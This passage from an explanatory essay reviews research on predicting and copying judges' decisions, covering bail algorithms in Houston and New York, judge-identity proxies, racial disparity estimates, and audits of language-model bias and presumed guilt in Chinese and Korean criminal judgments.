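*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses data with more cases per judge and a simpler decision to predict. It covers 22,361 bail cases heard by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrate either grants a personal bond, which releases the defendant without any upfront payment, or sets a sum of money as the condition of release. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of these cases.

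The researchers used decision trees to describe how each magistrate decided. Quite different trees can fit the same records about equally well, so a single tree may misrepresent what matters to a magistrate. They used a program that finds every simple tree that performs nearly as well as the best one. This collection is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The sets ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

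Manchanda and colleagues called a decision unexplainable if every tree in the magistrate's set got it wrong. Such decisions made up about 18% of cases overall, ranging from 2% to 33% depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and attributed each to a form error, information from outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew but the data left out. On one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond. In two other cases, men faced the same class of family assault charge, but one attack was much more violent, and only the other man got a personal bond.

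This check makes it plausible that missing facts explain many of the failures, but 100 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Magistrates' written reasons will often include a detail that isn't in the data. To know whether missing details caused the failures, one would have to check how often they also appear in cases the trees predicted correctly.

Before their next tests, Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplainable cases, which no good decision tree could predict. A tree with at most five levels of questions could then reproduce at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Before the removal, the best tree had reached about 85% for only four of them. The two steps used different programs, but removing these cases was bound to make the magistrates look more like algorithms.

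The trees differed from one magistrate to another. Those for magistrate 16 were wrong in about 6% of that magistrate's own cases and did much worse on cases before magistrates 1 and 8. Age was among the most important inputs for all 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 inputs for 12 of them, though the ranking doesn't show which way it affected their decisions.

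The researchers compared cases with similar ones before the same magistrate and before a different magistrate. The outcomes matched 76% of the time when the magistrate was the same and about 55% of the time when the magistrates were different, a rate the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

That description assumes that chance would produce agreement half the time. If two magistrates each refused 82.5% of defendants at random, they would agree in 0.825² + 0.175², or 71%, of cases. Agreement of 55% suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others, or that the sampled cases had a different mix of outcomes from the full data. Removing the unexplainable cases also removed many decisions in which a magistrate departed from their usual pattern, which probably raised the 76%. The gap between 55% and 76% is still good evidence that the magistrate matters, as long as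 "similar" cases before different magistrates were as alike as those before the same one.

A pooled model would hide much of this. Suppose one magistrate releases 70% of young defendants and 30% of older ones, another does the opposite, and the two hear equal numbers from each age group. The pooled model gives age no weight and predicts a 50% chance of release for everyone, although age matters a great deal to both magistrates. This removes the pattern noise, but neither magistrate thought young and old defendants should be treated alike.

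### Giving one model the judge's identity

Training a separate model for each judge leaves little data for most judges. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, instead trained each model on decisions by many judges, with the judge's identity as an input. They used 13,937 decisions of UK employment tribunals, which hear disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. The models predict whether the claimant wins, loses, partly wins or gets some other outcome.

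In one design, the model learns a list of numbers for each judge that summarises how that judge's cases tend to end. A component called a gate then sets how much those numbers count for each possible outcome. This raised macro-F1 from 49.59 to 52.66. A cruder way of adding the judge lowered it to 43.41, so the benefit depends on the design. When Sójka and colleagues trained a much larger language model and put the judge's identity in its prompt, the score rose from 57.22 to 60.07. Combining the larger model with the gate gave their best score, 65.21.

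These gains of about three points are in macro-F1, which gives a quarter of the weight to "other" outcomes, though they account for only 83 of the 2,091 test cases. When outcomes were weighted by how common they were, adding the judge to the language model's prompt raised its score by only 0.6 points.

The researchers also kept the text of each case the same, replaced the real judge with 32 others in turn, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For the best model, the average change was 0.141 on a scale where 0 means no change. That is about as large as a move from 50% to 75% in a yes-or-no prediction.

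But the test measures how the model uses a judge's identity, and another judge might not have decided that way. The model grouped judges who mostly issued procedural rulings, such as default judgments, separately from those who mostly decided on the merits. If tribunals give certain judges more of the routine cases, the judge's identity partly indicates the kind of case.

### Taking the judge's name out

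Training data can often identify the judge even without the judges' names, which a developer might delete to get the same standard for everyone. In the French data, knowing that a ruling came from Saint-Denis was enough to name the judge correctly 97% of the time. In other courts, the date narrows the choice further, because judges come and go.

Suppose judge A grants 80% of applications and judge B grants 20% from similar applicants. In one court, A hears 90% of the cases and B hears the rest. In a second court, the shares are reversed. A model given the judges' names predicts 80% for A's cases and 20% for B's. A model given only the court predicts 74% in the first court and 26% in the second. Deleting the names reduces the gap between predictions from 60 points to 48.

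Rosen and Culotta's model of criminal cases doesn't use the judge's name, but its inputs include the section of the court and the month and year. If each section has its own judge, these inputs identify the judge indirectly. The clerk's notes contributed far more to the model's predictions than the court section did, but notes can also help identify the judge, for example when a judge orders the same conditions in every case.

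A model that isn't given the judge's name could still pick up the judge's writing style from the text. Sójka and colleagues took the facts of each case from the final judgment because the original filings weren't available at scale. They acknowledge that judges may unconsciously tell the facts in a way that supports their decision, and that the numbers learned for each judge may partly capture writing style. Sometimes the wording also reveals the result. Zambrano notes that France's highest civil and criminal court introduces an argument with one phrase when it is going to reject the appeal and another when it is going to overturn the ruling, which may explain why some models predicted its decisions with at least 97% accuracy.

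Even an applicant's characteristics can act as a proxy for the judge. Among the six judges that Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta examined, LGBT applicants and minors disproportionately came before those with low grant rates, and succeeded much more often before the others. A model trained on those cases without the judges' names would learn that such applicants usually lose. It would treat the judge's effect on the outcome as a weakness in the applicant's claim.

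Judges' names can also reveal information about the case. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), as summarised by Zambrano, predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone, compared with about 50% for guessing. But a judge from the country accused of the violation normally sits on the case. The surnames therefore indicate which country was accused and roughly when the court ruled, and some countries lose more often for good reason.

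A developer can test whether the remaining inputs reveal the judge by training a second model to guess the judge from them. If it does better than chance, the inputs still contain some information about the judge's identity. Removing the court, the date and the text would make guessing harder, but the prediction model would lose information about which law was in force or, in an asylum case, whether a war had ended. Where a court sends its most complex cases to a specialist, the facts of a case also point to that judge, so concealing the judge's identity completely would require removing those facts.

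## New York bail decisions and a model that outperforms the judges it copies

Researchers scored the asylum, custody and Houston bail models by how often they matched the judge, which doesn't show whether the judge was right. Bail decisions in New York City allow a better test. In the years economists have studied, state law required judges to base pretrial release decisions mainly on the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court, and court records show whether released defendants appeared.

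The narrow legal question in bail decisions matters as much as the record of what happened later. A sentencing judge also considers punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may reflect another aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. New York's bail judges may have had other aims too, but the law gave them less room to pursue those aims.

### The missing outcomes

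Court records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty. Earlier human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, and those cases aren't a random sample.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but 20 of them tell the judge that they plan to leave the state. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, and 8 of the 80 (10%) miss court. A researcher who sees only the files might assume that the jailed defendants also had a 10% risk, and conclude that the judge jailed them for no good reason.

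Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, analyzed the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court, using the current charge, criminal record and age. The model was a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

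The comparison between the model and judges relies on courts having assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The model starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 80, so it is known how many of them missed court. If 9 did, compared with 12 of the 80 released by the strict judge, the model did better than the strict judge at choosing which 10 more defendants to jail.

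This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, but it can only test policies stricter than the lenient judges', so it can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even those judges jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen that the data left out.

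The strict judges chose poorly, jailing extra defendants from all levels of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges as a whole released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people facing minor charges and treating low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

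In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that courts following the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime and the other categories they examined also fell. Courts could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

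### Copying the judges

That model learned from what defendants did. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict only whether the judge would release each defendant. It still did better at reducing crime than the judges whose decisions it was trained on, though its improvement over them was smaller than the first model's.

A model trained to copy judges can rank defendants better than individual judges do because it learns their average decision. Suppose half of 100 defendants have a 10% risk of missing court and the other half have a 30% risk. Judges release 70% of the low-risk group and 50% of the high-risk group, so they favor low-risk defendants, but inconsistently. A model trained on their decisions learns those two percentages and ranks the low-risk group first. If it has to release 60 people, as the judges did, it releases everyone at low risk and only 10 people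 at high risk.

| Who decides | Low-risk released | High-risk released | Expected to miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who release 70% of low-risk and 50% of high-risk defendants | 35 | 25 | 11 |
| A model copying them | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Judges who release 50% of low-risk and 70% of high-risk defendants | 25 | 35 | 13 |
| A model copying them | 10 | 50 | 16 |

In the first two rows, the copy cuts missed appearances by 27% by consistently applying the judges' weak preference, though it has learned nothing about who misses court. The last two rows show that if the judges have the order wrong on average, perhaps because the low-risk defendants face more serious charges, the copy makes the mistake more consistently than they do. New York's judges were apparently right often enough for the gains from consistency to exceed these losses.

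Psychologists had found the same effect decades earlier. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He copied each psychologist by fitting a simple formula to their judgments, and found that the copies were, on average, slightly more accurate than the people. In 1979 Robyn Dawes collected this result and several like it. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, so higher means more accurate. A formula can also be fitted to the outcomes themselves, and the last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the gap between the people and that formula the copies closed.

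| Task | People | Formulas copying them | Formulas with random weights | Formula fitted to outcomes | Share of gap closed by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 71% |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 30% |
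| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 32% |

Dawes chose the weights in the random formulas by chance, except that he made each fact count in the right direction, so that better grades raised a prediction. These formulas did about as well as the copies or better. A copy can therefore beat the experts without having learned anything subtle from them. Most of its advantage may come from applying the same sensible rule every time.

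A short equation gives the condition for a copy to win. Split a judge's ratings of defendants into the part that the copy predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with that part. Then

$r = R\,m + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;c$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome, $m$ is the same correlation for the copy, $R$ is the correlation between the judge and the copy, and $c$ is the correlation between the remainder and the outcome. (Psychologists call a longer version of this the lens model equation.)

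If the remainder is pure noise, its correlation with the outcome, $c$, is zero, and the judge's accuracy is $R$ times the copy's. The copy is then more accurate than the judge whenever it does better than chance and the judge is at all inconsistent. But the remainder also contains whatever the judge noticed that isn't in the data. With $R = 0.8$ and a copy accuracy of $m = 0.3$, the judge's accuracy is $0.24 + 0.6c$, so the judge is more accurate than the copy if $c$ is above 0.1.

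The Houston paperwork contained reasons for decisions that the trees got wrong, which suggests that the remainder isn't always noise. But Kleinberg and colleagues' result implies that, for New York's judges as a group, noise hurt decisions more than the extra information helped.

### Defendants' faces

What counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. The New York models had no photographs. If judges reacted to a defendant's appearance, much of that reaction could not be predicted from the charge, record and age, so averaging removed it. A model trained with photographs could learn that reaction.

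Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tested this with judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a model to predict those decisions using only the pixels of each defendant's mug shot. The model accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions.

The face accounts for up to half of only the predictable variation in jailing. If all the recorded facts together explained 10% of the variation, for example, the face alone would explain up to 5%. A face also reveals facts that the file already contains, such as approximate age. *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the mug shot was still highly predictive after the researchers controlled for demographics, race, skin colour and facial features that psychologists had previously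 studied.

To find out what the model had picked up, the researchers generated synthetic faces, gradually altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, and asked people to describe the differences. This revealed two new features, looking well-groomed and having a heavy face. Judges were less likely to jail defendants with either.

Grooming might be relevant to a bail decision, for instance as a sign that a defendant has a stable home. But a model trained on jailing decisions would learn to use it either way, because grooming influenced the judges. A developer could test whether grooming helps predict missed court appearances once the other facts are known. If it doesn't, the developer has good reason to remove it from the model. This test requires data on whether defendants later appeared in court, since grooming would look useful if the developer only had the judges' decisions.

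The study also gives a reason for caution about adding richer data to a model that copies judges. More detail should improve the model by letting it capture good reasons that judges had but the file omitted. The same detail also turns influences that would have averaged out as noise into patterns that the model applies to everyone.

### Comparing defendants at equal risk

Sentencing studies have to choose which facts about a case to hold constant, but bail research can hold constant what matters legally, which is how a defendant would behave if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) shows how to do this even though nobody observes that behaviour for people in jail.

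In an invented example, judges release 78 of 100 white defendants, of whom 12 miss court, and 70 of 100 Black defendants, of whom 14 miss court. Suppose we knew that 20 of the white defendants and 25 of the Black defendants would miss court if everyone were released. Among those who would miss court, judges release 12 of 20 white defendants (60%) and 14 of 25 Black defendants (56%). Among those who would appear, they release 66 of 80 white defendants (83%) and 56 of 75 Black defendants (75%). Black defendants are released less often in both groups, so their higher average risk doesn't explain the whole 8-point gap in release rates.

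The numbers 20 and 25 are hard to estimate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts with an imaginary judge who receives cases at random and releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among that judge's Black defendants would be almost exactly the average risk for all Black defendants, and likewise for white defendants. No real judge is that lenient, so the researchers extended the pattern they saw across New York's judges, from strict to lenient, to estimate the imaginary judge's misconduct rates.

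Arnold and colleagues found that about two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently. The other third reflected differences in risk. They call the first part disparate impact, whether it comes from prejudice or from judges using race as a clue to risk, and they found evidence of both.

This result is stronger than most in the sentencing research because it doesn't depend on treating charges or criminal records as neutral facts. But it relies on the measure of misconduct. If that measure includes rearrest, and police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, it overstates Black defendants' risk, and some of the gap that looks justified by risk would also be discrimination.

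A model that copied these judges could learn the disparity too. A model trained on outcomes doesn't need the judges' view of anyone's risk, but it could still be racially biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones.

### Judges who make mistakes and judges who know more

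A judge who jails many people may predict accurately who will come back but consider a missed court date more serious than colleagues do. The economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data to look for decisions that no such preference could explain.

Suppose a judge releases defendants of one kind, 40% of whom miss court, and jails defendants of another kind. Based on records from more lenient judges, at most 20% of the jailed group would have missed court. The judge could have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people by jailing some of the first group instead of the same number from the second, so a wish to avoid missed dates can't justify the original choice. Private information about individuals can't justify it either, because the 20% limit already allows for the judge having jailed the riskiest of the second group. The remaining justification is that the judge cared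 about some difference between the groups other than risk, so the test has to specify in advance which differences may matter.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The others may also have predicted poorly, since poor predictions don't always produce a pattern that rules out every other explanation. In his simulations, letting a model decide only the cases in which judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting the model decide every case gave better or worse results depending on how one weighed missed court dates against jailing people.

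NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarizes a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of a US city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, but a small fraction did better. The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

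To find out why, Angelova and her co-authors collected details from case reports that the algorithm didn't use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict trouble particularly well. Adding the new details improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are only suggestive.

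In the earlier equation, the better judges have a high $c$, meaning that their departures from the usual pattern contain real information. A pooled copy would lose most of that information by averaging a few good judges with many weaker ones. Copying only the good judges would clearly be better, but a developer can identify them only from what their defendants did after release. Choosing the judges with the most predictable decisions would be a poor substitute, because a judge can treat out-of-state addresses consistently and still be wrong about them.

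The gains Kleinberg and colleagues found are also simulated, and results from real courts are less impressive. New York City later gave its judges a score, developed in a five-year, $2.7 million project, for how likely a defendant is to appear in court. In a hearing described in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, a contractor scored 25 out of 25 and the judge released him without bail. But such scores may not change many outcomes. In the first randomized field trial of one, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed the recommendations in 70% of the cases where they saw them. Their error rates in predicting new offences were no different from those of judges without the score.

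The score in that trial was the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. A later analysis of the trial found that following the score's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions on their own. The New York simulation is therefore not evidence that every risk tool outperforms judges.

### Decisions without a later outcome

In bail cases, failure to appear in court is a fairly clean outcome measure because the court itself records it, whereas rearrest also depends on the police. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model trained on rearrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and later rearrest data would keep matching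 its predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use failure to appear.

Other court decisions have much weaker checks, or none. In principle, an asylum decision could be checked against whether the applicant would suffer persecution after being sent home. But immigration courts don't track what happens to the people they refuse, and nobody learns what would have happened to those allowed to stay. In a custody case, a child lives under only one arrangement, so nobody can see how the child would have fared under another.

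Later outcomes, such as whether the offender commits another crime, help to judge a sentence meant to prevent crime. But if one judge would give six years for a robbery and another would give three, these outcomes can't show which sentence is proportionate, because nothing the robber does afterwards changes how serious the robbery was.

Where outcomes are missing, a developer might rely on agreement among judges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a similar approach for cases where experts all make the same choice, which leaves no outcomes for the alternative. The model can use their decision as the label if there is reason to think their consistency comes from expertise. But consistency can also come from a shared prejudice. In bail, a developer can look for evidence in similar cases where some judges chose release. In sentencing, the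 agreement is often the only evidence, even when it results from a rule such as the mandatory minimums for crack cocaine.

A model trained on prison sentences could be as consistent as the New York model, and it would outperform the judges if their departures from the average were mostly noise. The bail researchers could test that assumption because they knew which defendants had come back to court. For sentences, $c$ would be the correlation between a judge's departures and the deserved punishment, but no record shows what punishment was deserved. If a judge takes a year off a sentence because of remorse that the file doesn't mention, the model leaves out that reduction, and nothing that happens later shows whether the judge was wrong to make it.

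## Language models tested on Chinese sentencing records

In legal judgment prediction, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's decision, such as the offence, the article of law that applies and the prison term. Researchers usually score these models by how closely they match the court, because there is no record of the punishment each defendant deserved.

Many of these studies use Chinese records because China has published so many. A national rule required courts to put most judgments online from January 2014. In 2018, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues released CAIL2018. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases with the law articles, charges and prison terms attached.

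Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) report in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that models trained on CAIL2018 assign these labels with high precision. But they doubt that this counts as prediction, because judges write up the facts after deciding the case and may shape them to fit the result.

In criminal cases, the facts also tend to come from one side. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) argues that the fact descriptions in these datasets are the prosecution's account, even when the court acquitted. Suppose a man fails to repay a loan and prosecutors charge him with fraud. They will write that he borrowed the money intending never to pay it back. His intent may be the question the trial has to decide, but the model receives the prosecution's claim about it as a fact.

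The datasets also contain very few acquittals, so a model that always predicted guilt would rarely be wrong. The records leave out people whom prosecutors decided not to charge, many of whom may have acted similarly to those who were convicted.

### Changing one detail at a time

Hu and colleagues used Chinese judgments to test how language models respond to details that shouldn't affect a sentence. They took 1,100 judgments from an earlier dataset and chose 65 attributes to vary. Some describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others describe the defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge, or the trial itself, such as the level of the court. The attributes have 161 possible values in total, so the resulting dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 altered cases (1,100 × 161).

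The researchers removed cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery case. For each remaining case, they told each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and give a sentence in months, with no explanation.

The researchers tested 16 models from China, the United States and France, all released between January 2024 and January 2025. The main results cover 15 of them, run at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it normally picks the most likely word each time.

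The first of three measures is inconsistency, the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the attribute does. It counts any change in either direction. Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, so some of these changes may not be caused by the attribute.

Bias, the second measure, is a change that tends to go in one direction. For each attribute, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that can be written as

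$\ln(\text{sentence}_{iv} + 1) = \beta_i + \alpha_v + \varepsilon_{iv}$

where $i$ is the case and $v$ is the version of it, such as one with a male defendant or one with a female defendant. The term $\beta_i$ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each case that absorbs everything its versions have in common, including the crime. The bias is $\alpha_v$, which is zero for the reference version. If men are the reference and $\alpha_v$ is 0.05 for women, the model gives women sentences about 5% longer in otherwise identical cases. The last term, $\varepsilon_{iv}$, is whatever variation remains.

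The researchers wrote the altered versions themselves and kept everything else the same, so they avoided the problem of choosing controls that arises in studies of real sentencing. They still had to decide which attributes should not affect the sentence, but they didn't need to know what the right sentence was.

The third measure, unequal error, shows whether a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. In an example from the study, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased, but its errors are equal, at 50 months for each group.

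### How much the sentences changed

The median model changed its sentence in 17% of cases, and the average was higher because two models changed theirs in more than half. With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% threshold, about ten statistically significant biases would appear by chance. All but one of the 15 models had more than chance would explain. The median model showed bias on 26 of the 65 attributes.

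| Model and developer | Cases in which the sentence changed | Biased attributes, out of 65 | Average error, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B (DeepSeek) | 55% | 22 | 46 |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 17% | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 (Google) | 13% | 30 | 56 |
| GLM 4 Flash (Zhipu) | 8% | 26 | 73 |
| LFM 40B (Liquid AI) | 59% | 12 | 111 |

Hu and colleagues also found significant unequal error in 14 of the 15 models, but these unequal errors seem largely to be the same biases measured a second time. The models' sentences were generally much too long, so anything that made a sentence longer usually moved it further from the real one. Mistral NeMo, for example, gave women sentences about 8% longer than men's, and its error was 5.2 months larger for women. It gave ethnic minority defendants sentences about 13% shorter than Han Chinese defendants', and its error was 6.2 months smaller for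 them.

### Whether the biases came from the courts

Hu and colleagues report that the models' biases tend to resemble those that earlier research found in real courts. Their two examples are leniency toward women and harsher sentences for people whose household registration is elsewhere. (China registers each household in a particular place, which affects access to local services.)

Their detailed results don't support either example. They list nine models in which the defendant's sex had a significant effect, and six gave women longer sentences. Across the nine, women's sentences ranged from about 4% shorter to 11% longer than men's. For household registration, two of the listed models gave outsiders longer sentences and two gave them shorter ones. The comparison with real courts is also loose, because the Chinese study they cite concerned migrants from the countryside to the city, while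 the altered cases said only that the defendant was registered in another province.

The effect of court level is better evidence that the models learned from legal records, or at least from text about courts. At least eleven of the 15 models gave sentences 2% to 10% longer when the same case was before a higher court. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so court level is a useful sign of seriousness in real records. A model that has learned this association will apply it even when only the name of the court changes. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced, and a developer could prevent it by removing the court from the inputs.

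Hu and colleagues conclude that the biases don't all come from court records. Chinese judgments don't list judges' savings, yet one small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge was penniless than when the judge had savings of a million yuan. Six other models gave longer sentences when the judge was penniless. Sexual orientation also affected several models, though judgments rarely mention it. The models may have picked up associations from other text, or they may respond arbitrarily to a detail that no real case file would contain. Cleaning up the verdicts in the training data wouldn't remove these biases.

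### Are more accurate models more biased?

Models whose predicted sentences were closer to the real ones were biased on more attributes. Across the 15 models in the study, the correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased attributes was −0.70. Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in real judicial data, including the courts' biases.

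That could happen, and the arithmetic of averaging is a reason to expect it when a model trains on biased verdicts. But this correlation is weak evidence for it, because much of the correlation comes from LFM 40B, which had both the largest error and the fewest biases. Without LFM 40B, the correlation weakens to −0.42, and 14 unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong by chance about 14% of the time.

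Another, more mundane explanation is that a model that answers erratically tends to have larger errors, and its erratic answers make any bias harder to detect. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the number of biased attributes in Phi 4 fell from 39 to 12, although its average error barely changed, from 48 months to 51. Its answers became far less consistent, with the sentence changing in 77% of cases instead of 17%. Phi 4 may have favoured the same groups by as much as before, with the extra noise hiding the bias. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can mask bias, so counting significant biases is a poor way to compare models that differ in randomness.

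None of these models imitated a Chinese court well. Their average error was 65 months, and even the most accurate model was off by almost four years. They are general-purpose models, so one could be more accurate than another simply because it reads Chinese better or follows instructions more carefully. The count of biases also ignores their direction, so a model that had learned leniency toward women from the courts would have a count of one, as would a model that was harsher toward women without having learned this from the courts.

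A proper test would train copies of the same model on increasing numbers of verdicts and measure how much each bias changed and in which direction. If the copies trained on more verdicts were more accurate and also showed more of the courts' own biases, that would support Hu and colleagues' explanation. Comparing 15 unrelated models can't separate the effect of learning from verdicts from the effects of their other differences.

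The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and most were small. Newer ones could behave differently, although Hu and colleagues found no significant link between release date and bias within their sample. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined the halo effect, in which prestige improves how people judge someone, and the tendency to see victims as more virtuous. It found the models modestly less biased than humans on some measures but more prone to favour victims, and results varied between models and between runs.

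*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on decisions about emergency calls, in English and Mandarin. Demographic details affected the models' decisions mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was. Bias by sex was much stronger in Mandarin, and bias by race was stronger in English. Police dispatch isn't sentencing, but the results suggest that an audit using clear cases could miss biases that appear in close ones, and that findings from Chinese judgments may not carry over to courts that work in English.

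### Models that presume guilt

JudiFair measures how sentences vary with personal and procedural details. Another problem affects every defendant, because models trained or tested on the prosecution's account tend to accept it. Jeong and Lee call this guilty bias, and to measure it they collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals.

In 2025, Kepu Zhang and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, which was to supply the missing acquittals. They took real Chinese cases, had them rewritten so that the defendant was innocent, and trained a model on the result. The model worked through three questions used in many civil law countries: whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. The model wrongly convicted 9% of innocent defendants in rewritten cases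 from the same source, 48% in a second set of rewritten cases, and 83% in the real Korean acquittals. It also acquitted half of the Korean defendants whom courts had convicted.

Jeong and Lee think the model had learned to recognize artificial signs of innocence. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she stops reacting, then leaves and locks the door, believing she has fallen asleep. Real acquittals are subtler, as in a Korean case where a man grappled with someone who had punched him first, and the attacker died after they both fell. Their explanation is plausible, but the Korean test also used cases from a different country with different law, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

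Their own remedy adds a defence lawyer when the model is used, without changing how the model is trained. The same language model plays both judge and lawyer. At each of the three questions, it first answers as the judge, then writes the best defence it can find in the facts, and then decides again as the judge. If the defence succeeds on any question, the case ends in acquittal. The table compares results on the Korean cases with and without the lawyer.

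| Model | Innocent convicted, without lawyer | Innocent convicted, with lawyer | Guilty acquitted, without lawyer | Guilty acquitted, with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 58% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 62% | – | – |

Here "innocent" and "guilty" refer to the Korean court's verdict. The lawyer made a large difference to Qwen and Gemma but almost none to GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama convicted more innocent people with the lawyer than without. Even the stronger commercial models convicted most of the defendants whom real courts had acquitted.

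Jeong and Lee defend the rise in false acquittals by arguing that a false conviction is worse, and note that the fall in false convictions is generally larger. But these changes are percentages of groups of very different sizes. Suppose 1,000 people stand trial and a court would acquit 20 of them. At Qwen's rates, the lawyer reduces the number of innocent people convicted from 17 to 3 and raises the number of guilty people acquitted from 98 to 307. That is about 15 more false acquittals for each false conviction avoided. If the court would acquit 50 of the 1,000, the ratio is about 6 to 1.

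Jeong and Lee begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Whether their remedy meets that standard depends on how many innocent people stand trial. Researchers can't learn that number from a dataset with hardly any acquittals, because they can't tell how many of its convictions were wrong.

Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as shifting the boundary between guilty and not guilty more than improving the model's reasoning. That resembles moving the cutoff in a yes-or-no prediction. They also built a gentler version of the lawyer. With it, the model convicted more of the guilty but wrongly convicted 59% of the acquitted Korean defendants.

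A defence argument also can't supply evidence that the input leaves out. Many of the Korean acquittals were for lack of proof. If the description records that the defendant took the money but omits that the only witness was unreliable, the case looks the same as one that ended in conviction. A lawyer working from that description can make the model more reluctant to convict in general but can't identify which defendants had weak cases against them. Identifying them would require training data that includes the evidence and the defence's account as well as the prosecution's.

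### Clues in the wording

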